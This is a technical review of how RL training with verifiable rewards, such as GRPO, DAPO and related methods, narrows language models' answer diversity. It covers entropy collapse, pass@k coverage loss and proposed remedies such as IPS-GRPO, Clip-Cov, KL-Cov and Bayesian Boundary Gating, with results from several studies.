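N_i is the number of times outcome i appears in a group of G samples, A_i is its advantage, and Z′ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For an outcome that doesn't appear, N_i is zero and the exponential equals 1, so its new probability is the old one divided by Z′. If Z′ is above 1, every absent outcome loses probability, including the correct ones. Z′ is always above 1 when the group contains both correct and wrong outcomes and each correct one was more likely before the update than each wrong one.

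Such groups are common well before a policy becomes reliable, because errors tend to be scattered. A policy might give its favourite correct answer 20% of the time and spread the other 80% over dozens of different mistakes. Real training takes only a small step towards π̂ after each batch, but the step is in the same direction.

To test this, Fan and colleagues trained a small classifier on inputs representing a Persian cat, and counted both "Cat" and "Persian" as correct. At every group size they tried, the classifier settled on only one of the two labels, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation slowed it, while momentum and the AdamW optimiser, which is standard for language models, typically made it worse.

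Researchers still disagree about the best group size. *F-GRPO* (2026) cites one study that finds groups of two outputs per prompt theoretically justified and efficient, and another that recommends large groups for better coverage.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a much stronger result about real training algorithms in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They define a strategy as a set of outputs whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together during training updates. They show that a model trained with GRPO, or with either of two variants, DAPO and GSPO, will with high probability put nearly all its probability on one strategy per prompt. The proof requires a particular relation between learning rate and response length, which they say matches standard practice.

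They also report that accuracy dropped suddenly late in training in Qwen and Phi models, under five training recipes, and attribute the drops to lost strategies. The feedback loop alone wouldn't cause such a drop, since in the worked example accuracy rises towards 100% as the second answer disappears. Their explanation also depends on the theorem that a model must keep a minimum number of usable strategies to stay accurate across varied questions.

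### How narrowing spreads between problems

So far, each problem has had its own probabilities. In a real model, all problems share the same weights, so an update for one problem can change the answers to another.

The clearest evidence comes from problems the policy has never solved. Their groups contain no correct output, so the reward does not directly change how the policy answers them. If training on one problem did not affect the others, the policy would keep answering these unsolved problems much as the base model does. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on two sets of maths problems, one of 7,500 and one of 3,840, and counting the distinct final answers that each run sampled per problem. It compared these counts with those from the same number of samples from the untrained model.

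Training reduced the number of distinct answers, both overall and on still-unsolved problems. The trained policies solved new problems faster than the base model at first, but by the end they had solved fewer in total. Song and colleagues call this a transfer of diversity degradation, in which concentrating on one answer for solved problems makes the policy's answers to unsolved problems less varied too.

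Comparing the unsolved problems is complicated because the policy and the base model failed on different ones, which may differ in how many answers models tend to give. The total number solved avoids this complication and supports the same conclusion. Losing wrong answers is usually good, but on an unsolved problem the policy has yet to try the correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* reaches a similar diagnosis, attributing lost coverage to missing evidence on hard prompts combined with sharpening shared across all prompts.

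*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) proposes a mechanism for how the effect of a reward spreads from one context to another. Before choosing a token, a language model summarises the text so far as a long list of numbers, called a feature vector. When an update in one context affects another, part of the effect is proportional to the overlap between the two contexts' feature vectors. If the overlap is positive, rewarding a token in the first context raises that token more than any other in the second, whether or not it is appropriate there.

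The overlap is large in practice. The average cosine similarity between feature vectors from different samples was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When Tomihari trained the Pythia model with GRPO, its outputs became more alike in both meaning and style. This result fits the mechanism but doesn't establish it. The proof covers only one of two parts of the update, and the other part, which runs through the model's internal layers, can separate contexts better. The reward in this experiment also came from a learned reward model rather than a verifier.

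Fan and colleagues give a similar account, which they call semantic coupling. While their classifier trained only on Persian cats, its accuracy on Siamese cats fell, and faster when the two breeds had more similar features. Larger groups made this drop worse, although they had delayed the collapse on the Persian inputs. However, this is a weak test for lost diversity because "Siamese" earned no reward during training, so the classifier was partly just learning to avoid that label.

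Sharing between problems can also help prevent collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies a form of training without answer keys that rewards a model when its answer matches the majority of its own answers. In the paper's theory, one coupling between problems spreads collapse and another protects against it, so adding more problems may no longer cause collapse. It is unclear how far this applies to training with a verifier.

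### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose removing the factor p_i from the feedback loop by dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. With this inverse probability scaling (IPS), the logits move at the rate

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i · Σ r_k, summed over all outcomes k

The probabilities stop changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. For two correct answers, the log ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate −2(p_i − p_j), so the gap shrinks until they are equally likely. IPS therefore replaces the base model's 3:1 preference with an even split. This proportionality is a drawback when rewards are graded, because an outcome half as good as the best one still gets half as much probability.

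Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability by its frequency in the group. Suppose a group of eight contains five copies of correct answer A, one of correct answer B and two wrong answers:

| | Share of group | Reward after scaling | Advantage with GRPO | Advantage with IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5/8 | 1.6 | +0.58 | −0.17 |
| Answer B | 1/8 | 8 | +0.58 | +2.54 |
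| Wrong answers | 2/8 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.85 |

The update now strongly favours B and slightly discourages A, although A is correct. The algorithm sets a minimum for the estimated probability to keep such corrections from becoming too large.

The first test was a grid with several equally good peaks, where the ideal policy visits each square in proportion to its reward. In two dimensions, GRPO settled on one of four peaks, while IPS-GRPO covered all four and reduced the distance from the ideal policy from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the reduction was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

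The gains were larger on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, such as finding every causal graph that fits a set of observations. The policy was Gemma-3 4B, a language model. The molecule tests compared IPS-GRPO with REINVENT, an established method for designing drug-like molecules.

| Test | Measure | Standard method | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypoSpace, causal graphs | Share of valid answers found | 16.0% | 43.9% |
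| HypoSpace, 3D structures | Share of valid answers found | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| HypoSpace, Boolean formulas | Share of valid answers found | 9.5% | 60.7% |
| Molecules with a known synthesis route | Unique molecules scoring above 0.80 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| The same, stricter threshold | Unique molecules scoring above 0.85 | 418 | 1,580 |
| Molecules made only by amide-type reactions | Unique molecules scoring above 0.80 | 1 | 1,478 |

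The causal-graph result is sensitive to settings. The 43.9% is the best result from fifteen combinations of group size and minimum probability. The lowest was 17.6%, still above GRPO's 16.0%. The molecule counts show that the method finds more good molecules, but they don't measure how much those molecules differ in structure.

Sandhu, Sinha and Liu (2026) explain in *MIPS* why the method weakens as the number of outcomes grows. If a group of 16 contains 16 different outcomes, each has an estimated frequency of 1/16, whether its true probability is one in a hundred or one in a million. All rewards then grow by the same factor, so the correction disappears. Larger groups only delay the problem. Their alternative, MIPS, uses a second learned model to estimate each probability from a single sample. On grids with up to 262,144 squares, it stayed close to the ideal over a much wider range of sizes.

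IPS-GRPO has a different limitation in mathematics, where a typical problem has a single correct final answer. If outcomes are final answers, every correct sample in a group has the same frequency and gets the same scaled reward. GRPO's normalisation then cancels the scaling exactly, and IPS-GRPO becomes ordinary GRPO. The algorithm could protect different strategies only if it had a way to tell them apart.

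IPS also can't help a strategy that no longer appears in any group. Li, Galhotra and Cardie address this by storing varied correct solutions from the base model before training begins. During training, they replay a stored solution only if the policy has become less likely to write it than the base model was. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average pass@8 on six maths benchmarks to 46.9%, compared with 45.4% for GRPO and 44.2% for the base model. First-attempt accuracy was practically the same, at 24.9% compared with 24.8% for GRPO.

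## How token entropy falls as reward rises

The feedback loop between answers also operates at each token. Training makes the policy's favourite next tokens more likely, which lowers token entropy.

### A curve linking entropy to accuracy

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) on mathematics and code. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team used four algorithms (GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ and PRIME), by default without a KL penalty.

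In every run, entropy fell steeply at first and then slowly approached zero. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain. By step 800, 94% of the entropy loss and 93% of the accuracy gain had occurred, so the last two thirds of training contributed little to either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, reports a similar fall in entropy, from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, in an agent trained to search for information.

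Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted all their runs:

R = −a · e^H + b

R is accuracy on validation problems, H is token entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO, RLOO and PRIME, followed the same curve. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in code.

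Entropy cannot go below zero, so the formula implies a maximum accuracy of b − a, reached at H = 0. A run whose entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.05 has made 94% of the accuracy gain the formula allows, whatever a and b are.

### What the fit says about cause and effect

The forecasts show that entropy is a useful predictor in runs of this kind, but not that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy or that running out of entropy ends the gain. Both quantities change quickly early in training and slowly later, so a smooth curve could connect them even if neither affected the other. For example, learning to avoid mistakes raises accuracy and lowers entropy at the same time.

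A better test is to control entropy and see whether performance still improves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. After an early dip, entropy returned to about that value and stayed there. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising, so the policy did not have to lose entropy to improve. Its accuracy also overtook that of an ordinary run whose entropy had collapsed.

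*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports two runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048. Their entropy was nearly identical at each step, but the larger batch gave much better results throughout.

Cui and colleagues note that studies with other models or training data saw different entropy patterns. They also found no relationship between entropy and accuracy once they controlled entropy directly. Their ceiling is best read as a forecast for a standard recipe run unchanged, rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

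Very low entropy can still stall learning, because a group of identical answers earns identical rewards and so doesn't change the policy.

### Why entropy falls, step by step

At one position in the text, let π(v) be the probability of token v, and let Δz(v) be the small change that an update makes to its logit. The change in entropy follows in four steps:

1. The log-probability of v changes by Δz(v) − m, where m is the average of Δz over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Raising every logit equally therefore changes nothing.
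2. The probability of v changes by about π(v) · (Δz(v) − m).
3. Entropy is h = −Σ π(v) · ln π(v), so it changes by about −Σ Δπ(v) · ln π(v). The other term in the derivative is the sum of all the probability changes, which is zero.
4. Substituting step 2 into step 3 gives −Σ π(v) · (Δz(v) − m) · ln π(v), which is minus a covariance:

Δh ≈ −Cov(ln π(v), Δz(v))

When an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises if the update mostly raises the logits of unlikely tokens.

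Suppose there are three possible tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.802. This is what happens when one logit changes by 0.1:

| Change | New probabilities | Predicted change in entropy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the most likely token | 0.721, 0.186, 0.093 | −0.031 | −0.032 |
| Raise the least likely token | 0.693, 0.198, 0.109 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
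| Lower the most likely token | 0.679, 0.214, 0.107 | +0.031 | +0.031 |
| Lower the least likely token | 0.707, 0.202, 0.091 | −0.015 | −0.015 |

Raising a single token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−h), here about 0.45, and increases entropy if it is below. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts token updates into the same four cases, according to whether the token is likely or unlikely and whether it is rewarded or penalised.

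As in the feedback loop between answers, ordinary gradient training changes a token's logit, on average, in proportion to its probability times its advantage, π(v) · A(v). Entropy therefore falls when the tokens a policy already prefers also tend to earn more reward, as they usually do in a reasonably capable model. In a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between log-probability and advantage stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems than on hard ones.

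GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, but their effects on entropy don't cancel. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gave higher probability to its correct samples than to its wrong ones throughout training. Reinforcing the correct samples therefore removed more entropy than penalising the wrong ones added.

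Two tests of the covariance formula gave very different results, but they examined different quantities. Yu and colleagues computed the covariance over the whole vocabulary at each position, as the derivation requires. They found that it predicted the direction of entropy change in 95.5% of the intervals between neighbouring checkpoints, leaving out a run that failed. Hao and colleagues tested the estimate that Cui and colleagues use in their algorithms, and found almost no correlation (0.05 at most) with actual entropy changes. That estimate is a shortcut that compares each sampled token with the average over a batch, mixing positions with very different entropies. Hao and colleagues' own formula, which takes each position's entropy into account, had a correlation of about 0.4.

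### Loosening the limit on rare tokens

Cui and colleagues tried to prevent the fall in entropy by adding an entropy bonus to the objective. Coefficients of 0.001 or less had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. Later methods therefore change how particular tokens contribute to the update.

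DAPO changes GRPO's clipping limits to counter the fall in entropy. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of samples, and clipping stops a token from contributing to an update once its probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was sampled. The usual limits are 20% in either direction. A correct output can therefore raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. The upper limit mainly restrains rare tokens in correct outputs, whose growth would raise entropy. DAPO's change, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit to 28% and leaves the lower one at 20%.

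*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also concludes that clipping at the upper limit reduces entropy and clipping at the lower limit increases it. Jin and colleagues tested loosening each limit and found that Clip-Higher, which raises the upper one, ended with an entropy of 0.54, compared with 0.018 for the usual limits with four updates per batch. Loosening the lower limit to 28% instead gave 0.016, because rare tokens in wrong outputs could then lose probability faster.

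### Restraining the tokens that cost the most entropy

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act directly on the covariance, which is concentrated in a tiny share of tokens. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 over all tokens. Clip-Cov randomly picks high-covariance tokens, equal to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-covariance tokens in the update but adds a penalty when their probabilities move away from those under the policy that generated the batch. The penalty applies to the top 0.2% of tokens when training the 7B model and the top 0.02% when training the 32B model.

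After entropy levelled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. Switching from GRPO to KL-Cov raised average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32B model. On AIME 2024, the 32B model's accuracy rose from 21.8% to 36.8%. The team suggests that the larger model gained more because its pretraining gave it more to explore.

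Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, uses their formula to estimate how much each token's update will change entropy. It then multiplies the update by a weight between 0.7 and 1, with the lowest weight for the largest expected change, whether an increase or a decrease, since both can destabilise training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.6% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with STEER, compared with 44.2% with GRPO.

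Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, try to make the gains and losses of entropy cancel within each batch. Let I be the total expected increase from tokens that raise entropy and D the total expected decrease from the rest. Their method computes

λ = (D − I) / (D + I)

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ. If D is 3 and I is 1, λ is 0.5, and both totals become 1.5.

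Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.4% with this method and 45.5% with GRPO. Most of that gain did not come from preserving entropy, however. The method makes only one update per batch, and GRPO with the same restriction scored 50.1% even though its entropy still collapsed. (One table in the paper gives 45.5% for this restricted version, but the main results and the text support 50.1%.)

### How well the gains hold up

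Several of these papers tested the earlier methods against GRPO. Their benchmark sets and settings differ, so the scores are comparable only within a row:

| Average accuracy (%) | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.7 | 45.7 | 44.4 |
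| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 50.5 |
| Jin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.1 to 45.0 | 44.0 | 45.0 | 43.5 |

The last three rows are for the same model and training data, but KL-Cov's advantage over GRPO ranges from five points to below zero. At this scale, higher entropy doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

The case for controlling entropy is stronger in long runs. Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on up to 400,000 samples. Between 100,000 and 400,000 samples, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 9.9% to 9.4% with GRPO, but rose from 9.6% to 13.6% with Clip-Higher and from 10.9% to 15.0% with Clip-Cov. It rose from 13.1% to 16.2% with their own method, Entrocraft, which discards correct samples when entropy is below a target range and wrong ones when entropy is above it.

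Higher entropy was not always better in these runs. Clip-Cov's score on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, fell after 300,000 samples as the policy's entropy rose sharply. Training with a fixed entropy target also became unstable, because a policy that is usually right produces few wrong samples to learn from. The best schedule lowered the target steadily, from about 0.6 or 0.7 to between 0.1 and 0.2.

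One proposed remedy for falling entropy can speed up the fall. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy in words that link steps of an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in moments when a model checks its own work. The paper therefore adds a bonus to the advantage of high-entropy tokens. Hao and colleagues point out that these tokens undergo the largest entropy changes, so when entropy is falling, larger updates to them can accelerate the decline. Both they and Jin and colleagues observed this in training. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the method still had the second-highest average accuracy, 45.5%, with an entropy of only 0.017.

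### Clipping, reused samples and varied data

Besides the clipping limits, Jin and colleagues identify two other influences on entropy. One is how many updates the algorithm makes from each batch. Updates after the first are called off-policy because they use samples from a slightly outdated policy. Final entropy fell from 0.118 with one update per batch to 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Training reward rose, but average test accuracy gained less than one point. With Clip-Higher, where entropy was already rising, extra updates made it rise faster. Reusing samples therefore seems to amplify whatever change in entropy is already under way.

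The other influence is the variety of the training problems. Jin and colleagues grouped about 17,000 problems by similarity and trained on 616 from the largest groups. Final entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.118 for the full set. Average accuracy was slightly higher (45.1% vs. 44.1%), but pass@64 was lower (69.6% vs. 74.4%).

To find out which tokens make entropy fall, Jin and colleagues trained one model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages and another only on tokens with negative or zero advantages. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first model and 0.88 in the second. This fits the covariance account. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, but most sampled tokens are already likely under the policy, and rewarding those lowers it. Both models were less accurate than those trained with ordinary GRPO, so the positive updates can't just be dropped. Jin and colleagues instead adjusted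 the weight of positive updates to hold entropy near 0.2. This gave an average accuracy of 45.7%, the highest of their runs but less than a percentage point above the best GRPO run.

### Overconfidence in wrong answers

Jin and colleagues also link entropy collapse to poor calibration. They compared the average log-probability per token that the model gave to its correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses usually had higher values. After GRPO training, both sets of values had risen and the gap had narrowed. A negative entropy coefficient, which directly rewards low entropy, strengthened both effects, while a positive coefficient reduced them.

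Because the coefficient was changed deliberately, this is better evidence than a correlation observed in a single run. Part of the effect is arithmetic. The average negative log-probability of sampled tokens equals the entropy, so at an entropy of 0.018 a typical token has a probability of about 98%. When nearly every token is that likely, right and wrong answers cannot differ much in probability.

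This measurement shows how well a model's probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which is only part of calibration. A model's output can also include a confidence level in words, which may not match its token probabilities.

### When low entropy is harmless

Entropy can fall simply because a policy makes fewer mistakes. To see how large this effect can be, suppose that in the four-strategy example each output is a single token and the wrong outputs are 60 equally likely mistakes.

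| | Base model | Trained, even | Trained, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Entropy | 3.68 | 1.72 | 0.57 |
| Effective number of correct strategies | 4 | 4 | 1.2 |

Removing mistakes alone cuts the entropy by more than half. The concentrated policy's entropy is lower still because it has also nearly lost three strategies.

Yu and colleagues provide evidence that both causes operate in real models. In all 12 trained models they compared, token entropy was higher in wrong outputs than in correct ones, so shifting probability from wrong outputs to correct ones would lower the average even if neither kind became more uniform. The range of valid strategies also shrank to some extent in every trained model where they could measure it. In the same study, entropy did not rank training methods by accuracy.

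## Better first attempts, fewer problems solved over many attempts

Token entropy reflects how varied a policy's next tokens are, whether they lead to right or wrong answers. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in a given number of attempts, is a more direct test of what a policy has lost in training. If training removed only errors, the policy should solve at least as many problems as its base model, however many attempts each problem gets. In many experiments, trained policies instead solve more problems than their base models on the first attempt but fewer over hundreds of attempts.

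### Where the curves cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, plotted pass@k against k for a range of models before and after RLVR:

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 |
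| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Each pair of models received the same prompts, with no worked examples, and made up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models improved faster as the number of attempts, k, increased. The base models typically overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Models trained with two stronger recipes, Oat-Zero and DAPO, began with a large lead on AIME 2024, but their base models still overtook them. Programming and image problems showed the same pattern.

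On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, so the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can solve. As evidence, they measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model could plausibly have written them.

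That evidence is weak because it covers only 16 solutions to each of two problems, and because an average over tokens can hide a decisive step. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one token that the base model would choose once in a million tries raises perplexity by only about 1.4%.

The length of training also matters. One GRPO run used 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions, and kept others for testing:

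| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 67.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in test accuracy, while coverage fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose about three more points and coverage fell by more than four. The base model doesn't always score higher at large k, even in this paper's results. In a comparison of six algorithms, three finished slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the test problems, and all six finished above it on the easier MATH-500.

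Yue and colleagues also tried three changes that might have preserved coverage. Sampling 32 outputs per problem instead of 8 helped a little. A KL penalty with β at 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. Finally, they raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which flattens its next-token probabilities, until its token entropy matched the base model's. Coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the loss.

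### Problems gained and lost

Average coverage can fall even when a model improves on some problems, if its losses on others are larger. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) counted gains and losses separately. They sampled up to 8,192 solutions per maths problem and up to 16,384 for some logic puzzles, and also tested factual questions, science and code.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
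|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B, a vision-language model (maths only) | 781 | 3 | 4 |

These figures appear to count problems, although the paper describes them as counts of correct completions. For each text model, the maths categories add up to 1,547, which is the number of problems in the six maths benchmarks. The figures therefore measure coverage rather than the range of strategies a model uses.

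Some gains and losses would appear even if training changed nothing, because a rare success can turn up in one set of samples and not in the next. But chance alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it can't plausibly explain a split of 48 against 175, though it could explain the last two rows.

Larger models lost a smaller share of the problems they could solve before training, about 7% for ProRL and 1% for the two 14-billion-parameter models. Their training recipes also differed, so size may not be the reason. Several starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which can itself lower pass@k.

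ProRL learned to solve certain graph-colouring and visual-pattern puzzles that its starting model almost never solved. But on AIME 2024, it solved 83.3% of problems within 8,192 attempts, while its starting model solved 93.3%, a difference of three problems.

### More uncertain tokens, fewer distinct answers

Wu and colleagues also measured answer entropy, the uncertainty over a model's final answers to the same problem. It can fall while token entropy rises:

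| Models, before → after | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |

Token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO during training, but their repeated attempts at a problem became more likely to reach the same answer. Skywork and AceReason started from the same model, yet Skywork ended with lower token entropy and slightly higher answer entropy. A developer who tracked only token entropy would misjudge how varied the answers were.

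One explanation Wu and colleagues suggest is that longer reasoning contains more points where the text could branch. That fits DAPO, whose average response grew from 1,426 to 4,989 tokens, but not ProRL, whose responses shrank from 10,422 to 6,479. A simpler explanation may be that both recipes loosen the upper clipping limit, which tends to raise token entropy.

The fall in answer entropy may be harmless. Most of these maths problems have one correct final answer, so variety among final answers comes mostly from mistakes, and a more accurate model will show less of it. The counts of lost problems are better evidence of harm.

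### Training on problems the policy already solves

In their overtraining study, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for why coverage falls late in training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes, or epochs, through about 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. As mentioned earlier, success on the training problems kept rising after epoch 5 while test accuracy levelled off. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

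By the end of training, most updates were on problems that the policy already solved reliably. The share of problems with at least seven successes in eight attempts had grown from 16.0% to 64.3%. Further updates on these problems can improve accuracy only slightly, but they continue to reinforce the solutions the policy already produces most often, through the feedback loop described earlier.

For pass@256, Chen and colleagues count an update as overtraining much sooner, after a single success in eight attempts. The reasoning goes as follows:

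1. One success in eight suggests a success probability of 1/8.
2. At that probability, all 256 attempts would fail with probability (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15.
3. Pass@256 for this problem is therefore already almost exactly 1, and making the problem easier can't raise it.
4. Only problems with no observed success still have room to improve.

The first step is the weak one because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success probability. A problem with a true success probability of 0.001 is still solved at least once in about 0.8% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only about 23%. If every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then after one success in eight the average chance of failing all 256 attempts is about 0.1%. That is far larger than 10^−15 but still small enough to support the argument.

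The opposite error, treating a solvable problem as unsolvable, is more common. When a problem has a pass@256 of 99%, about 87% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the model can already solve many problems that look unsolved during training if it gets enough attempts.

### Learning only from problems with no observed success

To test the argument, Chen and colleagues trained separate policies on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in the current group. Training only on problems with zero successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes generally lowered pass@256, and the drop tended to be larger when the problems had more successes.

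Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every output is wrong. This experiment instead gave each wrong output a negative advantage, so each update made the sampled mistakes less likely. The probability they lost had to go to other outputs, some of them correct.

The policy in this experiment therefore improved without receiving a reward for any correct solution. This is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects coverage. It is weaker evidence that the policy learned new reasoning, because moving probability away from common mistakes can make solutions that the base model already wrote occasionally more frequent.

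### Bayesian Boundary Gating and what it costs

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which weights each problem by how much a small increase in its success probability p would raise pass@k. This rate of increase is k(1 − p)^(k−1). Since p is unknown, BBG starts by assuming that all values are equally likely, then averages the rate over the values of p that are plausible after m successes in n attempts.

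With n = 8 and k = 16, the setting in the main experiments, the weights are:

| Successes in eight attempts | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2.09 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.19 |
| 4 or more | 0 (no update) |

With k = 256, about 97% of the total weight would fall on problems with no successes. The smaller k still trains the policy somewhat on problems it solves occasionally, which helps first-attempt accuracy.

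BBG builds on W-RF, an existing method that multiplies the updates from correct outputs by 0.3, so that training relies more on discouraging mistakes. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@256:

| | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
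| W-RF, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy and avoided the loss of coverage. It expanded coverage beyond the base model's only on AIME 2025, where the ten-point gain is three problems out of 30.

However, BBG lowers accuracy on the first attempt. Its pass@1 was 1.9 points below GRPO's on MATH-500 and 2.5 points below on OlympiadBench. Chen and colleagues call the reduction notable and say BBG may be a poor choice when only a single answer counts. BBG also saves less computation than you would expect from its weights, because the policy must attempt a problem eight times before BBG can skip it.

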